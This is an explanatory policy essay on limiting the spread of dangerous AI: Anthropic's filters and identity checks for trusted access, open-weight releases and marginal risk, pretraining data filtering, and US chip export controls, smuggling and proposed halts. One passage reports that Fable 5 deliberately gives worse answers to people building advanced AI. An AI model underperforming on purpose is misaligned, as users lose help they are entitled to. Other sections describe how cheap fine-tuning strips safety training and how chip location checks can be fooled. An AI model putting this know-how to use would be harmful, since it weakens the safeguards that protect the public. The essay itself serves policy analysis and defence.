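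Fable 5's filters seem to be triggered far more often than this. Anthropic reported at launch that they acted in just under 5% of sessions, or just under 50 million per billion. A session can contain many requests, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but most of the customers affected were presumably innocent. When a filter flags someone by mistake, letting a weaker model answer does less harm than refusing outright.

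Counting flags for each account would help if the filter's mistakes were random. An innocent user who sends 20 requests would then have about a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged three times or more, whereas an attacker would be flagged nearly every time. But a security researcher who tests hospital systems for a living sends requests that resemble an attacker's all day, and will collect flags just as quickly. To tell the two apart, the developer needs to know something about the person.

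### What identity checks add

A know-your-customer check verifies who users are and what they want a service for before they get access. Banks use such checks to prevent money laundering. The main benefit for an AI developer is being able to relax its filters for people it has reason to trust.

Suppose verified security professionals send 900,000 of the million innocent requests that the filter flags, along with 9 of the 99 malicious ones. If the developer lets verified users through, the filter blocks only about 100,000 innocent requests. It now misses ten malicious requests instead of one, but the developer knows who sent nine of them, which should deter some people and would help the police afterwards. This trade-off might be worthwhile for cyberattacks that victims can recover from, but it wouldn't be for biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic.

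A developer can limit that risk by removing only the safeguards that block a user's work. In June Anthropic planned a programme that would give a small number of life scientists Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry restrictions but with its cybersecurity safeguards.

The checks have become stricter. In 2025 OpenAI verified organisations but not each person who used their accounts, as an analyst noted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). By 2026, individuals who wanted trusted access had to show a government identity document and pass further checks, including on the state of their device. Since 1 September they have also had to log in with a passkey held on a physical device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that those who don't comply can keep using ChatGPT but lose the extra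 access. In December 2026 Microsoft also proposed know-your-customer checks on AI users.

Passkeys make it harder to steal a trusted account, which matters because hackers have already run attacks through other people's AI accounts. But an identity check reveals little about intent. A government scientist working on a secret weapon may have a real passport and a respectable employer. OpenAI doesn't expect its programme to prevent all misuse. Such checks also cover only the customers of hosted models, so governments have considered similar ones for buyers of chips and cloud computing.

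### Objections to restricted access

Restricted access leaves out most of the people who need protection. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. Its roughly 200 partners were at most one in a thousand of these. Lindner thinks AI-assisted attacks could hit smaller companies disproportionately, because these companies may be unable to keep up.

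Organizations with access to Mythos can protect those without it, which is the usual defense of restricting access. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a small clinic in Kenya benefits once it installs the update, but this does nothing for software written specially for the clinic. Poorer countries also have fewer companies that a developer in California would think of inviting, and a local researcher may lack the documents or employer that a verification system requires. Anthropic says it intends to reach many more countries. Offering the model inside a software repair tool may be the fastest way to do so, because a tool with one purpose is harder to misuse and requires less trust in the customer.

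Loss of privacy is a more immediate problem for customers. A hospital that uses Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep its requests, which may contain confidential material, for 30 days. Anthropic promises not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns customers that safety monitoring may now make their data visible to the government. Keeping the records is useful because an attack spread over many requests may become recognisable only later. Clifford notes that a developer can also study broad patterns of misuse without staff reading individual conversations, and this should be the normal method. Identity documents need equal care, because a list of people with access to powerful hacking tools would be worth stealing.

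Others object to private companies deciding who gets access. A security firm with Mythos can offer its clients something that a rival without it cannot, and OpenAI's terms for its programme provide no appeal against a suspension. A government has a better claim to make such decisions, but the June order shows that it can make them badly. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The United States has so far taken only some steps towards such a process. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reports that an executive order directs agencies to define which frontier models it covers and to negotiate early government access, which remains voluntary. Until there is a law, developers could at least publish their criteria for admission, give reasons when they refuse someone, and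 let an independent body hear complaints.

The suspicion of commercial motives has some basis. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, dismissed the promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Developers also gain customers from their programmes. Google's Fairwind Program is open to government agencies, cybersecurity partners and Google Cloud customers, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, but applicants go through Google's cloud sales channels. Fable 5 limits distillation, and *Behold Mythos!* adds that the model gives worse answers to people who ask for help building cutting-edge AI. Both restrictions protect Anthropic from competitors.

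Yet withholding a model from the public costs a company sales, and independent reviewers confirmed that most of the flaws they checked were real. OpenAI also restricts its strongest cybersecurity models, despite Altman's scorn. A restriction can serve both safety and profit, so a company's motives matter less than whether outsiders can verify the danger, as they have for hacking. The limits on building AI are harder to justify this way, because outsiders cannot distinguish slowing the spread of dangerous models from slowing a competitor.

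## Should model weights be released to everyone?

Developers should probably publish the weights of most models but withhold any that would give attackers much more capability than they already have. A developer that withholds a model by mistake can still publish it later, but it can't recall weights it has already published. Deciding which models to withhold is difficult, partly because no safeguard yet stops a skilled person with the weights and the right data from misusing the model.

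### What publishing the weights changes

All the controls that Anthropic used on Fable 5, from its filters to the June shutdown, depended on keeping the weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall the model or monitor its use, and others can easily remove the safeguards trained into it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that users can also weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for legitimate work. Licences offer little protection. People allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

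Releasing the weights gives users privacy and a model that nobody can take away, even if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt. Outside researchers can examine and alter the model's internal workings, which hosted services rarely allow. Companies can build products on it without paying a competitor for every request.

Countries with few AI chips have the most to gain from released weights. According to Gomes, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer AI chips. China and the United States together have 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world has 52. A government without these chips cannot train an advanced model, but it can download a small one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. Without that option, it may have to send its citizens' data to a foreign company.

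Many of these benefits do not require the most powerful models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open models, recommends cheap, specialised models for most work and frontier models only for the hardest problems. Withholding a few of the strongest models would therefore sacrifice much less of the benefit than ending open release.

### How much harm does one release add?

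Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open models and other tools. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 attempts at some attack succeed now, and 12 would succeed after a release. Attackers might use the new model in all 12, but it would account for only two of the successes. If the release also doubled the number of attempts from 1,000 to 2,000, there would be 24 successes instead of 10, so an estimate has to include people who would not otherwise have tried.

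Two governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 just before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the hosted version, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026. K3 scored 32% on a test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, compared with 24% for the open model GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed. K3 failed all 41 tasks that required running its own code through flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest closed models succeeded at 20 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

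Publishing K3 added a moderate amount of hacking ability beyond what GLM-5.2 already offered, and apparently none at the hardest level. The closed models are a poor baseline because the testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers face. An attacker who cannot get past those safeguards gains a lot from an open model of the same ability. If Moonshot had published a model that could do 20 of the V8 tasks, such an attacker would have gone from being able to do none of them to about half.

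The answer changes as models improve. By December, AISI had found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, so releasing K3.1 Pro's weights in November probably added much more risk than releasing K3's did in July. But the next open model of similar ability will add very little risk, because attackers already have K3.1 Pro.

Developers who rely on marginal risk alone can miss a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise the success rate of attacks by 5% over the previous one. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, yet the rate ends up 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A developer should therefore also compare its model with a limit that stays fixed when competitors release new models.

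### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, it assessed whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger version to reach "High" capability. In biology, that means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also assessed whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

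In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by making the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained it on hacking contests and on biology problems that it could use a web browser to solve.

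In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3, a closed model below the High threshold, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. They had not fine-tuned the other open models in the same way, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

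This is a much better test than counting how often the published version refuses, because attackers can change that version. But OpenAI built the model, chose the threshold and made the release decision itself. A state could also spend more than OpenAI assumed in the test, and better fine-tuning methods may appear years after the release. Some developers disclose far less. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta published its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

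### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Safety training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, so a little more training can bring that knowledge back. Filtering the training data is meant to stop the model from learning it at all. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A less strict version used a second AI model to check some of the flagged documents and put back those it classified as harmless.

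The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general knowledge, and no better than chance on one version of a test about biological threats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the material that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand.

Filtering a model's pretraining data gives less protection than it seems to. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse it for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues think the dataset is harder to obtain than the computing, since the test questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. Filtering may therefore work best for knowledge that is hard to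 find in public.

A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered well. They note that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves, which limits how much the model helps. Circuit breaking, another technique, which scrambles how a model processes harmful material, made it harder for the model to use such passages. None of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

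Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later made the filtering more precise by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents weakened the model much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

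Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by making the model worse at medicine. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them in one of every 50 training steps to push the model away from predicting medical text correctly. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This is a 20-fold improvement, but still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training.

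Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that work with proteins instead of ordinary language. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, which could help someone design a dangerous virus. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave and had little effect on other proteins. Fine-tuning restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with the size of the model, so filtering could become a serious obstacle in much larger ones. However, most of the relevant protein data is public, so an attacker could find it more easily than expert documents about weapons.

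Filtering also denies knowledge to specialists who have legitimate uses for it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep dangerous knowledge in separate parts of a model. Training on virology, for example, mostly changes a small virology module, which the developer can later delete. The developer could publish the model without that module and offer the complete version to approved laboratories as a hosted service. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and the deleted knowledge was hard to restore by fine-tuning. The method is still experimental, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not used it in its products.

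These experiments used models far smaller than the ones that matter most. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*), about 400 times as many as the largest model in any of the experiments. Less thorough filtering may have no noticeable effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biology scores. Hacking will probably be harder to filter out than virology, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

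### The July 2026 letter and its critics

Kimi K3's release also started a political argument. US officials reportedly considered banning Chinese open models, and on 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published their open letter against restrictions. Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that the letter doesn't mention China. It appeals instead to American competitiveness.

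The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It also compares open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve.

The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Users of open-source software can install a repair when someone finds a flaw, but if an open model turns out to help make weapons, attackers have no reason to install a safer version.

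Dario Amodei, whose company did not sign, replied in an Anthropic statement on 27 July. He opposed a ban because it would stop legitimate American businesses from using the models but not the people likely to misuse them. He agreed that open models widen access and strengthen competition. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, since a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* makes a similar point about vaccines, which might not arrive until many people had died.

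Amodei's objection is stronger for biology than for software, so developers should be more cautious about publishing a model that is good at virology than about one that is equally good at finding bugs.

Both sides have commercial interests. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and that companies such as Replit, which build on other developers' models, want cheaper ones. Anthropic sells access to closed models. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reports that Trump adviser David Sacks warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. The Axios article placed OpenAI on Anthropic's side, but OpenAI signed the letter within days.

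### Would restrictions push the problem out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk to less visible places, because people would turn to informal copies, smuggled chips, or providers outside Western rules. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

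These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not that restrictions leave the total risk unchanged. An employee who uses a forbidden chatbot mostly wants convenience. A ban could still stop amateurs who lack the contacts to find an illicit copy, even if it failed against states.

Gomes also notes that closed models share the vulnerability to fine-tuning, since the $0.20 attack worked through OpenAI's service. That is a good reason to control fine-tuning on hosted models, but a host can inspect the training examples and close the account, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy. Gomes would instead build safeguards into chips, which could record training runs and limit unverified work. Existing chips would lack these safeguards, and removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing that a limit on large jobs would not prevent it.

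Özcan and colleagues propose graded release, in which a developer makes a model more open only as evidence grows that the developer can manage the risks. The developer might start with a hosted service, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them only if neither the service's users nor the researchers find a serious danger. This is more practical than treating all models alike, but publishing the weights still can't be undone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists staged release and monitoring after release among the unsolved problems.

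### One country's restraint

Companies also have no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish, so one can release what another considers too dangerous, as Özcan and colleagues point out. The same is true of countries. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but they had no authority over a Chinese company's decision to publish them. American rules also have a gap, since the White House's voluntary testing framework exempts open-weight models, as Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports.

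In Raschka's December figures, the best open model, which was Chinese, trailed the closed frontier by 93 days, and the best American open model trailed it by 177. The gap would still have been 93 days if American developers had published no weights, and would have been 177 days if Chinese developers had published none. If Anthropic had published its best model, the gap would have disappeared. Restraint by the leading developers therefore delays the spread of their newest capabilities by about as long as their lead, currently a few months.

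Withholding a model may be pointless when a comparable one is already available. Developers sometimes make the same argument when they only expect somebody else to publish one soon. Several developers can each use that prediction to justify a release that none of them would otherwise have made.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and accepts that the tests would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic would threaten it too.

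## Can governments stop AGI from spreading as they tried to with nuclear weapons?

Governments can probably slow the spread of AGI, but they are unlikely to control it as tightly as nuclear weapons. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments can limit who gets enough of them. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and anyone who has the weights can copy them.

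Nuclear controls were only a partial success. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, including North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined it. No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon.

### The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*

The best-known plan for controlling AI much as governments control nuclear weapons is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want governments to track AI chips the way they track enriched uranium, and to help protect model weights the way they protect weapons secrets. AI companies would screen their users, much as DNA suppliers screen orders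 for dangerous sequences.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to restrain each other through the threat of sabotage. If one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, or seemed likely to lose control of it, its rivals could corrupt the training run, hack the data centre's cooling system or, as a last resort, bomb the building. A state that expects sabotage has a reason not to try. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

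Terrorists have no giant data centre to threaten, and some don't fear retaliation. The plan is therefore to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states altogether, while accepting that great powers will have it.

This is why Hendrycks and colleagues would protect weights against well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but not against the most capable states. Keeping out those states would require the highest level on RAND's security scale. They think reaching it could take years and would drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They worry more about the publication of weights than about theft by a superpower, and they propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as good at virology as an expert.

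The comparison with DNA suppliers is weaker. A supplier can check an order against a list of known pathogens, but harmful requests to a model often look innocent.

The plan also depends on great powers not sharing their models. Sabotage could stop a state from finishing a training run, but bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of a finished model stored elsewhere. If a company in that state published the weights, terrorists could get them too.

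### How far does the comparison with uranium hold?

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight and enrichment | Yes, but there are millions | Only the copies they know about | No |
| Can outsiders see it? | Sometimes, from enrichment plants and the traces they leave | Large data centres, but not a few servers | No | No |
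| Can people copy it? | No | Not without an advanced factory | Yes, within hours | Yes, even in a conversation |
| Does using it consume it? | Yes | No, but chips wear out and become outdated | No | No |
| Can someone make it in secret? | With difficulty | With great difficulty | Yes, with enough chips | Yes |
| How many peaceful users does it have? | Several hundred reactors | Many thousands of organisations | Hundreds of millions of people, mostly through hosted services | Nearly every AI developer |

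Chips are the closest match to uranium because they are physical objects that are hard to make. But uranium is easier to inspect. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, whereas a bomb normally needs about 90%, so inspectors can distinguish peaceful from military material by measuring it. They can't do this with chips, because the same chip can train a medical model or a model to attack hospitals.

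Inspectors also know roughly how much uranium a bomb requires. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as about enough for one. Nobody knows how many chips AGI requires, and the number falls as methods improve.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the computing power used to train a model has a correlation of more than 95% with its performance on standard tests. This is a good reason to control chips. But the models they compare differ about a thousandfold in computing power, which can make large gains in efficiency, like DeepSeek-V3.2's over GPT-4, look small.

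Weights and algorithms are more like blueprints. But a bomb blueprint is useless without uranium, while stolen weights need only a modest number of chips to run. Controls on AI also burden more people, because AI has more peaceful users. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with nuclear power to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. Few governments would willingly give up AI, so a similar bargain might guarantee countries access to hosted models.

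### How chip controls work

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of chip controls that starts with licences. Anyone selling high-end chips would have to tell the government who was buying them and whether the buyer planned to pass them on. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every time they resold or moved the chips.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but its policy has changed several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, used to presume that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists some of the conditions. The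 exported chips may have no more than half the total processing power of those shipped to American customers, and the exporter must tell BIS which customers in China and certain other countries will use the chips remotely.

A licence shows only where chips are supposed to be, so somebody has to check. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare the chips with the records. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose installing tamper-evident cameras and making owners prove that they have scrapped any chips they declare broken, since an owner could otherwise write off working chips and sell them.

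The timing of inspections also matters. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering as part of its annual defence bill in November 2026, would require some mechanism for detecting the diversion of exported chips, such as "periodic" inspection. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The objection is sound, because a smuggler who knew the date could borrow servers to show the inspectors.

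Location checks could cover many more chips than inspectors can visit. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip time. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

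This method can usually identify the right country, except near borders. A smuggler could still disconnect the chip from the internet, or extract the secret key that identifies it and have a computer in Singapore reply instead. A chip that stops replying would give investigators a lead, but chips in legitimate data centres lose their connections too.

*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends these timed checks, with inspections when the results are suspicious. It also warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the paper, says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that his team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks did.

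The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

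A stricter control would make chips stop working unless someone regularly renewed their authorisation. If each chip needed a new cryptographic signature every three months, a smuggler who was refused new signatures could use the chips for three months at most. But whoever issued the signatures could switch off a foreign hospital's computers during a trade dispute, and anyone who stole the signing key could keep every smuggled chip running. Hendrycks and colleagues believe updates to the chips' built-in software could provide such controls without a physical redesign, but in 2025 *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rated controls built into hardware as lacking even working prototypes.

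### How many chips get through?

Smugglers have moved enough chips to China to seriously weaken export controls, but nobody knows exactly how many. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) found records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. Trade records also showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These are minimum figures, because Kondi counted only chips named in the documents.

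Trade statistics suggest much more smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is suspicious.

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in those two years. Such estimates depend heavily on the share of smuggling assumed to go undetected. The total is twice the known amount if investigators have found half of the smuggled chips, but ten times the known amount if they have found a tenth.

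Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, shows how hard it is to check where exported chips end up. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese companies. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that when Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had found nearly all of them in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

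Some suspicious orders should have been easier to notice. A firm in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total, so a supplier could have asked where the firm planned to install them.

### The November 2026 rule on remote use

Chinese companies don't have to smuggle chips if they can rent them abroad. Until November 2026 this was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

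A US rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the data centre serves companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

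The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is far below the tens of thousands needed to train a frontier model, so the rule also covers many data centres that would only run models. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. Operators already providing such services have 90 days to obtain a licence.

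The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The requirement should make smuggling through these countries harder, but it also burdens honest companies there.

It is too early to tell how well the rule works. The rule depends on suppliers knowing who will use their chips, which front companies will try to hide. But losing remote access would hurt Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

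The same rule removed a special export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The immediate effect is probably small, because the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the system that included this category. But as a result, US policy now comes much closer to treating chips like uranium than to treating weights like weapons secrets.

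### How far behind are China's own chips?

Export controls would matter less if China could make enough good chips itself, but for now it can't. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. In total, Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

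They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, mainly because export controls deny China the machines needed to make the densest chips. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting thousands of weaker chips, but this slows communication between them.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia illustrates the difference. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment outside to estimate the site's electrical capacity. They concluded that its working chips were equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range would be only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

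Horinger is also good evidence that governments can detect very large projects. A foreign analyst can use images to find the building, see its cooling fans turning and roughly estimate its computing power. Such images would not help find a few servers in an office basement.

A shortage of Chinese chips also limits proliferation elsewhere. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off the global rollout of its AI chips because it could not meet demand at home. If that changes, countries that cannot get American chips will have another supplier, and American licences will matter less to them.

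China's best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models, even though China has far less computing power. Rented and smuggled chips, distillation and better algorithms probably all helped China keep up. Chip controls may have made Chinese models slower and more expensive to develop, but they have not kept China far behind.

### Why chip controls limit training more than use

Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips working closely together, often for months, but running one copy requires only enough chips to hold the weights and do the calculations. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Each H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two standard servers with eight chips each could run it.

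Suppose a hostile group wants 30,000 chips to train such a model, and export controls block 99% of them. The remaining 300 would be far too few for the training run but enough to run 18 copies of a model someone else had trained. Controls that block nearly every chip can therefore stop a group from training a model but still fail to stop it from running one whose weights it has downloaded.

Chip controls still limit how much someone can do with a finished model. A state that wants a million AI agents to search for software flaws needs a large data centre, and a shortage of chips may force it to choose between running its current model and training the next one. The controls don't constrain a terrorist who needs help with one biological weapon, because that takes far less computing power.

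China's weaker chips are also more useful for running models than for training the largest ones. TechNode (2026) reports in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that DeepSeek already serves a substantial share of one model's live traffic on Huawei's chips.

Even training becomes harder to control over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a training run that needs 30,000 chips today would need only about 1,100 in three years. This decline is a major reason the policy researcher Helen Toner doubts that non-proliferation can work for long. Governments could monitor ever smaller groups of chips, but they would have to watch many more harmless users.

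### Verified halts, bans and the Manchester Compact

Some people want governments to stop dangerous AI from being built at all. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what an internationally verified halt would involve. Inspectors would need to know where AI chips were and how they were being used. Limits on training would be enough if nobody had yet built a dangerous model, but otherwise authorities would also have to restrict running and modifying existing models.

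One kind of halt would stop the production of new AI chips, which come from only dozens of advanced factories. Rival states could use satellite images and electricity data to check that the factories had closed, without seeing anyone's code. This is probably the easiest kind of halt to verify, but it would leave the millions of existing chips in use, so it would work best if it began early.

A halt that began after dangerous models had spread would be much more intrusive. Governments might have to shut down data centres or check every job they run, ban some research on algorithms, monitor leading researchers and perhaps even control home computers. The paper acknowledges that such measures would greatly expand governments' power over AI, but argues that waiting would make still harsher ones necessary. Even governments that don't yet want a halt therefore have a reason to build the means of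 verification now.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium unrealistic. Armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a moratorium, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They are right that a promise without verification would be weak, but the chip tracking they recommend would provide part of that verification. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether it was complying, so no human inspector would learn its secrets.

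In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Reason, 2026, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*). Congress has not passed it. As the article's title suggests, one objection is that the ban would cover AI that people already use. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This would affect fewer ordinary uses but might be harder to enforce, because developers already use AI for much of their research.

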